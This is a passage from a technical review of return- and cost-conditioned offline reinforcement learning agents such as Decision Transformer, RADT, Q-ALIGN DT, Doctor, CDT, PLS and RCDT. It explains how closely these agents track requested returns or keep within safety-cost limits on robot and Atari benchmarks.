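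In plots by Paster and colleagues, ESPER's average results were close to the target as long as the target was among its labels, but they do not report a tracking error. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its clustering step is sensitive to training settings. In an environment without randomness, each episode ideally becomes its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

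### What conditioning on success guarantees

Some users only want a result that is good enough. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* analyses an agent that imitates only those recorded episodes that count as a success. Its policy follows from Bayes' rule in the same way:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The paper proves that this policy never has a lower chance of success than the recorded behaviour, from any situation and with any amount of chance. The relative gain is at least as large as a quantity called action-influence:

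action-influence = (standard deviation of the chance of success across recorded actions / mean chance of success)²

The gain may be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, the action-influence is 0.0001 and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, whereas always taking the better action would raise it to 0.505.

Action-influence also equals the χ² divergence of the policy from the recorded behaviour, a standard measure of how much the two differ. Before deployment, an evaluator can therefore compare the action probabilities of the conditioned model with those of a plain imitation model on successful episodes held out from training. If the probabilities hardly differ, conditioning will change little. This may have happened in a pricing simulation by Rawat. With random demand, a return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible revenue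 and plain imitation earned 96.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

The guarantee also applies to exact targets, if success means earning exactly the requested return. If 5% of the recorded shifts earned 12 points, an agent that is asked for 12 and follows the formula exactly will earn 12 in at least 5% of its own shifts. The rest could earn any amount. In the problem with actions A and B, requesting 10 raises the share of returns equal to 10 from 25% to 50% but lowers the average return from 2 to 0.

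As that example suggests, the guarantee applies only to success as defined, so it can fail for the user's real goal if the definition is a proxy for that goal. Suppose the user wants a high average return from A and B. A faithful definition rescales the returns to between 0 and 1 (−10 becomes 0, 4 becomes 0.7 and 10 becomes 1) and counts each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The alternative is to count an episode as a success if its return reaches a threshold.

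| Episodes that count as success | Share of A | Share of B | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (recorded behaviour) | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Faithful definition | 42% | 58% | 2.3 |
| Return above 3 | 33% | 67% | 2.7 |
| Return above 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

The threshold of 3 doubles the gain, because it separates the two actions more sharply and still favours the better one. The threshold of 5 separates them more sharply still, but favours the wrong one. The paper gives an exact rule for a single decision:

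gain with proxy / gain with faithful definition = √(action-influence with proxy / action-influence with faithful definition) × correlation

The correlation between how good the actions are by the proxy and how good they are by the real goal is 1 for the threshold of 3 and −1 for the threshold of 5. In the paper's example, 99 volatile actions average 0.5 and one steady action averages 0.9. Moderately high thresholds beat the faithful definition by a wide margin, but beyond a certain point they select the volatile actions and do worse than the recorded behaviour.

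### Checking a proposed target

Three questions about the log can help identify a bad target before anyone runs the agent. A target that passes may still not be met, because a trained network's output may not depend on the request.

1. Is the target in the data? Count the recorded episodes with a return near the target. If there are 10 in a log of 10,000, α is 0.1%, and the theorem multiplies the effect of any chance in the environment by about 1,000. If the request also includes a safety cost, count only the episodes that match both numbers. When the count is very low, choose a target with more episodes around it or collect more data.

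2. Is it in the data from this starting state? Repeat the count with only those episodes that passed through the agent's starting situation with the same number of steps left. In the depot example, the full log contains shifts worth 1 point but none of them began at the depot. If the count falls to zero, the target may still be feasible by joining parts of different episodes, but that takes a method that estimates values.

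3. Did the recorded episodes reach it by choice rather than chance? Take the episodes that hit the target and note which actions they contain. Then find every recorded episode with the same actions in the same situations, whatever it earned, and average the returns. For a target of 10 in the luck problem, the hits all used A, and the A episodes average 0. The average is a better guess at what the agent will achieve than the target is. In long episodes, exact matches are too rare for this. An evaluator can instead train a model to predict the next situation, once with the return label as an input and once without. If the label improves the predictions, it carries information about luck. In the gambling task, Paster and colleagues found that agents whose labels helped such a model performed worse.

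## Getting an agent to land on a requested return

In 2021, Chen and colleagues asked trained Decision Transformers for a wide range of returns in Atari games and simulated-robot tasks, and compared each request with the average return achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task. In the game Pong and for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the achieved returns nearly matched the requested ones. In Seaquest, the agent sometimes exceeded the highest return in its training data.

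Chen and colleagues plotted robot results only for the "medium-replay" logs in D4RL, the standard benchmark for learning from recorded data. D4RL offers several logs for each robot. A "medium" log comes from a single half-trained policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. Most of its episodes earn about the same return, so a model trained on it has few examples of what to do for a different return. A medium-replay log records what an agent did while it was training up to that level, so it contains episodes from every stage of learning. A "medium-expert" log is half medium and half expert data.

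The seven-target sweep by Tanaka and colleagues covered all three kinds of log. Decision Transformer's mean absolute error over four robots was 12.7 on the medium-replay logs, 17.3 on medium-expert and 28.5 on medium. The last figure is no better than an agent would get by always scoring 50, so on the medium logs the return input gave almost no control over the score. The medium-replay errors of 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker fit the 2021 plots fairly well, but the error of 20.4 in Pong does not.

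### Why the request has so little effect

Tanaka and colleagues tracked the return-to-go through whole episodes of Ant, a four-legged robot, to see what goes wrong. With Decision Transformer, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every target. The robot kept collecting reward at the same pace long after it had earned the requested return.

They suspected the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that passes information between the tokens of its input. For each token i, it computes a weighted average over the tokens up to that point:

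z(i) = Σ α(i, j) · v(j), where the weights α(i, j) add up to 1

Decision Transformer's input mixes returns, states and actions, so attention weight on states leaves less for returns. In the first attention layer, the token used to predict the next action put most of its weight on states and very little on returns. This is only suggestive, because it comes from one layer of one agent. Changing the design and measuring the error again gives better evidence.

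Their redesign, Return-Aligned Decision Transformer or RADT, takes the returns out of the main sequence and feeds them back in through two added modules. The Sequence Return Aligner is a separate attention step in which states and actions can attend only to returns, so the full weight of 1 has to go to them. The network then adds the result z to its representation x of the state or action:

x′ = x + (1 + λ) · z

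where λ is a learned scaling factor. The Stepwise Return Aligner changes layer normalization, a routine step that brings the numbers inside a network to a common scale:

x′ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(x) + β

Small networks compute a scale γ and a shift β from the return-to-go at the same time step, so changing the return-to-go rescales and shifts everything the model has computed about that step. RADT took about 28% longer to train than Decision Transformer.

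With RADT, Ant's return-to-go levelled off near zero. These are the mean absolute errors for Decision Transformer and then RADT:

| Log | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 23.2 → 3.5 | 7.2 → 1.8 | 12.2 → 4.4 | 8.1 → 4.0 |
| Medium-expert | 22.0 → 9.2 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 17.2 → 11.0 |
| Medium | 37.3 → 26.3 | 36.9 → 36.3 | 16.3 → 6.5 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

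The average falls from 19.5 to 10.8, or by 45%. In three of the four Atari games, the error roughly halved. In the fourth, Qbert, it fell from 184 to 41, which is still worse than always scoring 50. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% for the robots and 34.4% for the games, and its results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%. The numbers in the introduction look like the share of the error that remained.)

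RADT made practically no difference on the medium log for HalfCheetah. The change from 36.9 to 36.3 is far smaller than the variation between training runs, and an agent that always scored 50 would do better than either. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that log. RADT makes the network use the requested number, but it can't supply examples of slower or faster running that the log lacks.

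The network may not need the whole history of return-to-go values. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest one should matter, because the difference between two successive values is a reward the agent has already collected. Their model feeds in the latest value through layer normalization, much like the Stepwise Return Aligner, and its score on one Hopper log rose from 68.3 to 99.4. They measured only scores, so this isn't evidence about tracking. Tanaka and colleagues measured tracking with each module alone. On the medium-replay robot logs, the error was 19–59% of Decision Transformer's with the stepwise module and 32–93% with the sequence module, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument. In the Atari games, the sequence module did at least as well as the stepwise one, and using both worked best. Wang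 and colleagues allow for such cases, since past rewards can help when they aren't obvious from the observations.

### Why the method with high scores tracks worst

RADT keeps Decision Transformer's training loss, which doesn't account for the return an action will produce. A value function, Q(s, a), can provide an estimate of the return an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues acting. Researchers can train one from the same log, and its effect on tracking depends on how they use it.

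Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one in QT, the method that scored higher than Decision Transformer but followed its targets less closely. QT minimizes

imitation loss − α · Q(s, action chosen by the model)

where α sets the strength of the push. Suppose a user asks the courier agent for 6 points. The imitation loss favours the easy orders that couriers took in 6-point shifts. The second term favours the best-paid order, exactly as it would if the user had asked for 15. The stronger this term is, the more the results for different requests run together at the high end.

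QT goes further in the same direction when choosing actions. Hu and colleagues enter several returns-to-go, collect one proposed action for each, and carry out the action with the highest estimated value. This is sensible if the goal is the best score, since the user doesn't have to search for the return-to-go that produces it, but the return-to-go no longer serves as a request for a particular return.

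In the sweep by Yang and Zhang, which ran from 0 to 100 (expert level), an agent that ignored the request and always scored c would have a root mean squared error of

√[(c − 50)² + 833]

or 28.9 if c is 50. QT's average error of 34.2 is worse than that. On the medium-expert log for Walker, its error was 63.7, the same as for an agent that scored about 107 whatever the user asked for.

### Penalizing results in the wrong order

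Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses the value function only to check that higher requests lead to better actions. During training, they add a random amount δ to all the returns-to-go in the input and compare the model's action before and after. If the request went up and the estimated value went down, or the reverse, the model gets a penalty:

penalty = |Q(s, action after the change) − Q(s, action before it)|

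Otherwise the penalty is zero. Suppose the courier agent picks an order with an estimated value of 9 when asked for 8 points, and one with an estimated value of 7 when asked for 12. The higher request led to the lower estimated value, and the two values differ by 2, so the penalty is 2.

The penalty doesn't specify how far apart the two values should be, so an agent that chose the same order for every request would never be penalized. The spacing has to come from the imitation loss, which still ties each return-to-go to the actions recorded with it. Yang and Zhang also tried a version that rewards the model for widening the gap between correctly ordered actions. Scores fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker, probably because the model exploited errors in the value function.

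They also give a theoretical reason why ordering should help. In the error bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues for finite logs, one term grows with the number of policies the model could represent, and the ordering rule excludes many of them. With five actions and five possible requests, there are 3,125 ways to assign an action to each request in a given situation, but only 126 keep the actions in order of value. But the term depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so in this example it shrinks by only about 12%, much less than the measured improvement.

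The value function has to keep learning along with the agent. Yang and Zhang train it on the actions the agent would choose if the request were somewhat higher, so that it learns to judge good behaviour as well as typical behaviour. When they froze it after initial training, the tracking error rose from 9.2 to 28.0 on the medium logs. Most of the increase came at low targets, where the robot fell over in the first few steps and received almost no reward.

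Q-ALIGN DT acts as a maximizer when asked for a very high return. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealized assumptions, its choice of action becomes the same as QT's as the requested return grows. A user who wants the highest score can request it, and the agent can still respond to lower requests.

### What the wider sweep measures

These are the root mean squared errors from Yang and Zhang's sweep:

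| Robot and log | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.1 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 8.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 16.9 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
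| Walker, medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Walker, medium | 30.7 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 6.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

RADT's average error is 13% lower than Decision Transformer's in this sweep, but it was 40% lower (10.0 versus 16.8) in Tanaka and colleagues' own test on the same nine logs. The two tests use different error formulas, but the range of targets probably explains more of the gap. Yang and Zhang used one range per robot instead of one per log. For HalfCheetah, they used targets from −280 to 12,135 points with all three logs, although the medium and medium-replay logs contain little or nothing in the upper half of that range.

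Most of the difference comes from the medium-replay log for HalfCheetah, where RADT had its smallest error in the narrow test, 1.8, and its largest in the wide test, 50.2. Requests far above the returns in the log must have made the robot run much worse than it otherwise could, since a ceiling on its performance wouldn't produce so large an error. An agent that always scored 40 would have an error of only about 31. A plausible reason is that the requested return always affects RADT's output, even when the number is unfamiliar, whereas an unfamiliar number mostly leaves Decision Transformer's behavior unchanged. On the other eight logs, RADT still had a lower average error than Decision Transformer, 14.4 against 20.2.

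The wide sweep also favours agents that can reach higher returns. On the medium log for HalfCheetah, Decision Transformer's best score is about 43 and Q-ALIGN DT's is about 65, because its value function helps it find better actions than those typical of the log. An agent that matched every request up to 43 and stayed at 43 for higher ones would have an error of about 25. With a ceiling of 65, the error would be about 12, close to the 12.4 that Yang and Zhang measured for Q-ALIGN DT. Much of Q-ALIGN DT's lead on this log therefore reflects its higher ceiling, and most of its remaining error comes from requests above that ceiling. On the medium-expert log, which includes expert episodes, its error was only 1.2.

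Q-ALIGN DT also adds a convolution to the network that mixes information from neighbouring time steps before the attention step. The convolution alone lowered Decision Transformer's average error from 21.4 to 19.3, the ordering penalty alone lowered it to 12.8, and the two together lowered it to 9.1. RADT, which has no value function, still beat Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three Hopper logs.

The ordering penalty is less useful when rewards are rare. In AntMaze, where a robot navigates to a goal, the rank correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.36 on one log and 0.26 on another, compared with 0.94 on a Hopper log. With correlations that low, the value function often puts actions in the wrong order. On the second AntMaze log, Q-ALIGN DT scored 73.2 and QT scored 83.7. Yang and Zhang don't report tracking errors for these tasks.

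### Checking the action before taking it

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use a value function while the agent is acting. Their method is called Doctor, and the results here come from the paper's 2026 revision. It starts from a formal definition of a feasible target. Let Q*(h, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a after history h and then continues as well as possible, using only actions for which the log supports reliable estimates. The attainable values at that point are

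V(h) = {Q*(h, a) for every such action a}

and a target g is feasible if V(h) contains g or values arbitrarily close to it. If the courier has one delivery left and the available orders pay 2 and 5 points, a request for 3 is infeasible, even though it lies between two attainable values.

This definition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of feasible because it assumes the best possible continuation. Suppose a courier has four deliveries left and can choose an order worth 0 or 5 points each time. The courier can earn 10 by taking two orders of each kind. But with the best continuation, the first choice leads to a total of either 15 or 20. Those are the only attainable values at the start, so a request for 10 counts as infeasible. An agent that always picks the action with the value closest to the remaining request would still earn exactly 10, by taking the two 0-point orders first and the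 two 5-point orders afterwards.

Doctor applies this nearest-value rule with estimates. It trains one transformer to fill in hidden parts of recorded episodes and to estimate values. At each step of an episode, it then does the following:

1. Draw several targets at random from a narrow band around the requested return-to-go.
2. Have the model propose one action for each.
3. Estimate the value of each proposed action.
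4. Carry out the action whose value is closest to the original request.
5. Subtract the reward and repeat. (With a discount factor below 1, the remainder is also divided by that factor.)

For example, a user asks for 12 points and the model proposes four actions, for targets of 10.5, 11.4, 12.2 and 13.1. The actions' estimated values are 13.0, 12.3, 14.5 and 15.0. Doctor carries out the second action because its estimated value is closest to 12, although the third action's target was closer. QT's rule would pick the fourth, which has the highest estimate. If every estimate is below the request, Doctor's rule also picks the highest, so a very high request again makes the agent maximize.

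Pei and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a single decision:

|g − Q*(h, chosen action)| ≤ ρ + 2ε

Here ρ is the gap between the request and the closest true value among the proposed actions, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates for those actions. The factor of 2 arises because the estimates for two actions can be wrong at once. Suppose the request is 12 and ε is 1. One action has a true value of 12 and an estimate of 13, and another has a true value just under 14 and an estimate just under 13. Doctor picks the second because its estimate is closer to 12, and misses by almost 2. With more proposals ρ tends to shrink, provided the model proposes actions with values around the request, but ε doesn't. The bound doesn't extend to whole episodes, where chance and repeated estimation errors can add up.

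To test requests for returns that the data covers poorly, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return episodes from the medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker. In their plots, Doctor's returns were closer to the requested ones than those of Decision Transformer and MTM, a similar model without the value check. This included many targets near or above the highest return left in the log. On Hopper, Doctor matched requests more closely as the number of proposals rose from 2 to 300. With only 2 proposals, it behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned agent. Removing the value check raised the mean absolute error on the medium logs from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 for Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker. The Hopper difference is small compared with the variation across the three training runs.

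An agent can still overshoot a low request. In a maze where the agent gets more reward the closer it is to a goal, single runs with requests of 10, 40 and 80 returned 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Every step in this maze gives some reward, so a return of 10 may not have been feasible.

Pei and colleagues also used EpiCare, a simulator in which an agent chooses treatments for patients with eight different artificial diseases. The log came from a cautious simulated clinician. They requested 40% and then 80% of the highest return in the log, and compared the results with plain imitation:

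| Request | Achieved return | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the log's maximum | 22% higher than imitation | 52% fewer than imitation |
| 80% of the log's maximum | 65% higher than imitation | 40% fewer than imitation |

Decision Transformer's and MTM's results barely changed when the requested return doubled. Doctor's return rose by about 35%, with about 25% more adverse events. This is evidence that the request moves Doctor's return in the right direction, but not that Doctor achieves the return requested. It can't have met both requests, because its return would have had to double.

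### Choosing between the three remedies

| | What changes | What it needs | Where it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADT | The network | A log with varied returns | Requests beyond the log; logs where most returns are alike |
| Q-ALIGN DT | The training loss | A value function that ranks actions correctly, and some tuning for each log | Tasks with rare rewards; returns above its ceiling |
| Doctor | The choice of action during use | Accurate value estimates, and varied proposals near the request | Biased estimates; some low requests |

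No published test compares all three methods. Yang and Zhang included RADT but not Doctor, and Pei and colleagues included neither of the other two. Their error figures come from different sets of targets, so they can't be used to determine which method comes closest to the requested return.

Q-ALIGN DT and Doctor both use a value function, but Doctor needs its estimates to be accurate, while Q-ALIGN DT only needs them to rank the actions correctly. If every estimate is 3 points too high, Q-ALIGN DT's penalty doesn't change, but Doctor will pick an action with an estimated value of 12 and a true value of 9. Q-ALIGN DT is therefore the safer choice in a task where values are easy to rank but hard to measure. Doctor's advantage is that it checks every action against the actual request. It proposes and checks the actions in one batch, which adds little time (0.013 seconds per decision, against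 0.010 for Decision Transformer). RADT is the simplest of the three to train and should be enough if users only request returns that are common in the log.

A few test runs can correct some of the remaining error without any retraining. Yang and Zhang took agents trained on the medium-expert log for HalfCheetah and used the requested return to make the robot run at a given speed, a task the agents had never been trained on. They tried 40 requests each for the slowest and the fastest speed, kept the best ones, and drew a straight line between them to set the requests for all other speeds. The score for this task is a penalty for missing the target speed plus a small penalty for effort. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142 per episode, while Decision Transformer averaged −765 and RADT −755. With 5 test requests instead of 40, Q-ALIGN DT scored −159. The same correction did little for the other agents because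 their speed didn't change steadily with the request, so the best requests for the slowest and fastest speeds poorly predicted the right requests for speeds in between.

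## Keeping an agent within a requested safety cost

A user who requests a return usually wants the agent to land on it. With a safety cost, the user usually sets an upper limit and wants as much reward as the limit allows. Researchers write this as a constrained problem:

maximize E[return] subject to E[safety cost] ≤ B

E stands for the average over episodes and B for the limit, so single runs may still go over it.

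Many older methods solve the problem for one value of B by adding a cost penalty to the training objective and adjusting it until the estimated cost fits the limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out two weaknesses of this approach when the agent learns from a fixed log. The first is that errors in the cost estimates can make an unsafe policy look safe. If every return estimate is 3 points too high, the best action still looks best, but if every cost estimate is 3 too low, a policy with a cost of 12 seems to satisfy a limit of 10. The second is that a new limit requires retraining. The paper's own model, Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), takes the limit as an input instead.

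### When the two targets conflict

CDT extends Decision Transformer with a second label, the cost-to-go. The user enters a cost as well as a return, and the code updates the cost-to-go in the same way as the return-to-go.

The agent may be able to reach either target alone but not both together. Suppose these are the best shifts in the courier log:

| Red lights | Highest recorded return |
|---|---|
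| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 |

A user asks an agent to earn 15 points and run at most 2 red lights. The log contains shifts that earned 15 points and shifts with 2 red lights, but none with both. The agent could earn 15 points but run 4 red lights, or stay within the limit but earn fewer points. Ordinary training doesn't determine which target it should prioritize.

Liu and colleagues settle it by adding altered copies of recorded episodes to the training data. They repeat the following steps many times:

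1. Draw a random cost from the range in the log, such as 2 red lights.
2. Draw a return higher than any recorded episode earned at exactly that cost, such as 15 points.
3. Find the recorded episode with the highest return among those at or below that cost. Here it is the shift with 13 points and 1 red light.
4. Copy this episode, raise all its return labels by 2 and all its cost labels by 1, and leave the situations and actions unchanged.

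The copy is now labeled "15 points, 2 red lights", but its actions come from a shift with 13 points and 1 red light. The agent therefore learns to accept a lower return when it can't achieve both the requested return and the requested cost. It also learns that a cost below the requested number is acceptable. Ordinary hindsight labels don't teach this because they always match the actual cost exactly.

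Always copying the best episode is risky in a noisy log because its result may be due to luck. For example, a reckless courier who happened to meet only green lights would be copied for many requests. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues filter out isolated episodes with unusually good results and sample from several episodes near the best one.

The researchers tested CDT on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. With the altered copies, the average cost was 0.72 times the limit. Without them, it was 1.54 times the limit, and the agent exceeded the limit on all five tasks. The copies lowered the average reward only from 85.0 to 83.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. A plain Decision Transformer with a cost input averaged 4.42 times the limit. When the researchers held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target, the cost of the version without copies rose past the limit, while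 the cost of full CDT stayed below it.

They also varied the requested cost. The achieved cost rose with the request, stayed under it, and levelled off for requests above the highest cost in the log. But the logs were unusually well suited to this test, because Liu and colleagues had collected them by training an agent under gradually looser limits and had then thinned them so that no combination of return and cost dominated.

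They suggest a simple check of how strongly the returns in a log favour exceeding a limit. It is the highest return among episodes at or below the limit minus the highest return among those at or above it. In the table, that is 13 − 15 = −2 for a limit of 2, so the shift with the highest return breaks the limit. If the difference is clearly positive, the behaviour with the highest return is also safe. When Liu and colleagues removed the unsafe episodes with high returns, even methods that ignore cost became much safer. The check compares logs for a single task, and lucky episodes can distort it.

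### How far the cost lands from the request

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots requested against achieved cost for trained CDT agents on several other tasks. One agent exceeded the requested costs, violating the limit. Another stayed far below them, giving up reward unnecessarily. A third exceeded the requested cost for some requests and stayed below it for others.

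The reward target in these plots was always the return of the best episode in the data. This is a common choice, but many of the resulting requests combined the highest reward in the data with a low cost, and the data may contain no episode with both.

The achieved cost can fall when the requested cost rises. In Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. The paper's CDT baseline averaged a cost of about 45 when given a target of 20, and about 32 when given a target of 40.

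The paper proves a theorem about the form of this gap. Let z be the requested pair of return and cost, and J(z) the pair the agent achieves on average. Episodes last H steps, the log contains n episodes, and the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Then, for both numbers in the pair,

|J(z) − z − (H²/√n) · F(z)| ≤ bias(z) + remainder

J(z) − z is the gap between the achieved and requested levels. The next term is the part of that gap that comes from having a limited log. F is a random function with an average of zero that depends on which episodes ended up in the log, so another log of the same size would give a different F. Once the agent is trained, F no longer changes, so test runs can reveal it. F is also smooth under mild conditions, so a test at a request of 10 provides information about a request of 11.

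This part of the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many episodes halve it. The theorem can't be used to predict how large the gap will be. With 200 steps and 10,000 episodes, H²/√n is 400, twice the highest possible cost, and the size of F is unknown before testing.

The bias doesn't shrink as the log grows. If outcomes are nearly deterministic and rewards carry no other noise, it is

bias(z) = 2 · C · H² · ε / η + H² · √(m/2)

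Here ε is the chance that a step has an abnormal result, and η measures how densely the recorded episodes cluster around the requested pair. C is the larger of 1 and the highest such density from any point in an episode. The last term depends on m, the mismatch between the exact conditioned policy and the closest one the network can represent. A pair that is rare in the log has a small η, so it can have a large bias. The remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the theorem is about large logs.

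### Recalibrating the request

Because the gap is smooth and stays the same after training, a user can measure it and adjust the request to compensate. Suppose a company wants its courier agent to average at most 10 penalty points a week. The company runs 20 simulated weeks at each of three requested penalty levels, with the same reward target throughout.

| Requested cost | Mean achieved cost |
|---|---|
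| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 24 |

If the company simply requests 10, the agent will exceed the limit by 7. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct all requests, because the agent overshoots by 4, 7 and 4. But the limit lies between the first two results, 9 and 17. Between these, the achieved cost rises by 8 while the request rises by 5, or 1.6 per point. A straight line therefore gives

request = 5 + (10 − 9) / 1.6 ≈ 5.6

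At a request of 5.6, the estimated cost is exactly 10, so even a small measurement error could put the true average over the limit. If the weekly cost has a standard deviation of 3, the mean of 20 weeks has a standard error of 3/√20, or about 0.67. With a margin of two standard errors, the company should aim for a cost of about 8.7, which gives a request of about 4.8. That is slightly below the lowest request tested, so the company should test it before relying on it. Cost may also not follow a straight line between two tested requests, and the company would have to repeat the measurement after changing the reward target or retraining the agent. If the limit applies to every week, the company can interpolate a high percentile of the weekly costs instead of the mean.

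In this example the company tests the agent in a simulator, where exceeding the limit does no harm. On a real robot, the tests themselves can be dangerous. The paper's method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL or PLS, chooses the tests so that they stay within the limit too. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to noisy measurements and attaches an error margin to every point. The margin is narrow near tested requests and wide far away from them. PLS fits one such curve for return and one for cost, both over pairs of requested return and requested cost, and proceeds as follows:

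1. Start from a pair that is known to be safe, usually one with a very low cost target.
2. Run the agent, measure the average return and cost, and update both curves.
3. Extend the set of safe pairs outwards. If the upper end of the cost estimate is 7 at a safe request of 4, and cost can rise by at most 2 per point of request, then with a limit of 10 requests up to 5.5 are safe too.
4. Among the safe pairs that might allow a further extension, test the one with the most uncertain cost.
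5. When the remaining uncertainty is small enough, look for the safe pair with the highest return, and keep that pair for regular use.

The error margins are wider than the two standard errors in the example above because the guarantee has to hold for all candidates and all rounds of testing at once. With 100 candidate pairs and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the paper's formula gives a margin of 4 standard deviations in the first round and 5 in the tenth.

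The paper proves that there is at least a 95% chance that the expected cost stays within the limit in every round of testing and afterwards. The proof assumes a safe starting pair, a correct Gaussian-process model of the agent's results, and a known ceiling on how steeply cost can rise between neighbouring requests. In the experiments, the researchers set this ceiling to zero, which would be correct only if the request had no effect on cost. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and safety in them depended on how accurate the fitted curves were. The paper reports a few unsafe deployments during testing, after which the method quickly returned to safe requests.

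The experiments used nine robot tasks with cost limits of 20 and 40, and each test ran for 20 episodes. Of the seven methods, only PLS kept its average cost within the limit on every task at both limits. The most useful comparison is with CDT, which has the same network design and training settings as PLS but chooses the request differently. The CDT baseline always requested a cost equal to the limit and the highest return in the data.

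| Task and limit | Cost as a multiple of the limit: CDT → PLS | Reward: CDT → PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 20 | 2.23 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| Drone-Circle, 20 | 1.12 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Ant-Run, 40 | 1.10 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Hopper-Velocity, 20 | 0.12 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Walker2d-Velocity, 40 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

In the first three rows, recalibration removed a violation and slightly reduced reward. On Hopper-Velocity, the agent had been too cautious, and recalibration increased its reward by letting it use more of its allowance. On Walker2d-Velocity, PLS found a better request, but the agent still used none of its allowance. PLS can find the best request for a given agent, but it can't add abilities the agent didn't learn from the log.

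### Training with a penalty for cost

Recalibration leaves the agent's training unchanged. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training itself has the wrong aim. Imitation with a cost label teaches an agent to match the requested cost, but a user with a limit has no wish for the agent to use it up. Their method, RCDT, keeps both inputs of CDT and minimizes

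weighted imitation loss − η · Q + λ · C

Q is the estimated future return of the action the model chooses, and C is that action's estimated future cost. The weights in the first term are larger for recorded episodes with a high return and a low cost. For example, with a reference level of 2 red lights and a sensitivity of 1, the cost part of the weight is 0.88 for a shift with no red lights, 0.50 for a shift with two, and 0.12 for a shift with four.

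The strength of the penalty, λ, adjusts itself during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (estimated cost − reference cost))

If the estimated cost is 14, the reference is 10, and the step size is 0.01, λ increases by 0.04. λ falls again once the estimate drops below 10.

The reference cost is fixed for each log, but the user can choose any limit later, so the penalty is equally strong whether the user asks for a cost of 10 or 40. This could make the agent too cautious when the user sets a generous limit. Like QT's preference for high-value actions, the penalty could therefore weaken the match with the request.

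Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 tasks from the benchmark that averages cost ratios over three limits. RCDT averaged more than its limit on 5 of the tasks and CDT on 11. These are the averages for the benchmark's three groups of tasks:

| Group | Cost ratio: CDT → RCDT | Reward: CDT → RCDT |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (17 tasks) | 1.09 → 0.95 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
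| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.95 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.69 |

Bai and colleagues also removed parts of RCDT to see what each contributes. Without the cost penalty, the cost ratio on a simulated swimming robot was 0.82 instead of 0.46, with the same reward. But they tested this on only three tasks, and plain CDT was already well within the limit on all of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty prevents violations on harder tasks. On CarCircle1, one of the tasks where CDT exceeded its limit, RCDT's cost ratio was higher than CDT's (2.14 against 1.78).

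Tests with poorer logs show more clearly whether a method exceeds the cost limit. When the researchers kept only the 60% of episodes with the lowest returns for the HalfCheetah robot, CDT's cost rose to 1.64 times the limit and RCDT's to 0.75 times. When they kept only the top and bottom 20% for Hopper, CDT's cost was 1.50 times the limit and RCDT's was 0.86 times.

Bai and colleagues also extend the coverage bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of targets, with coverage now meaning the share of episodes that match both. As printed, their inequality for cost bounds only how far the cost can fall below the request, although the steps of the proof seem to work in both directions. They note that the same reasoning applies to more than two targets. Each added target makes matching episodes rarer. If three targets are independent and 10% of episodes match each one, only 0.1% match all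 three.

### Ruling out actions the budget can't cover

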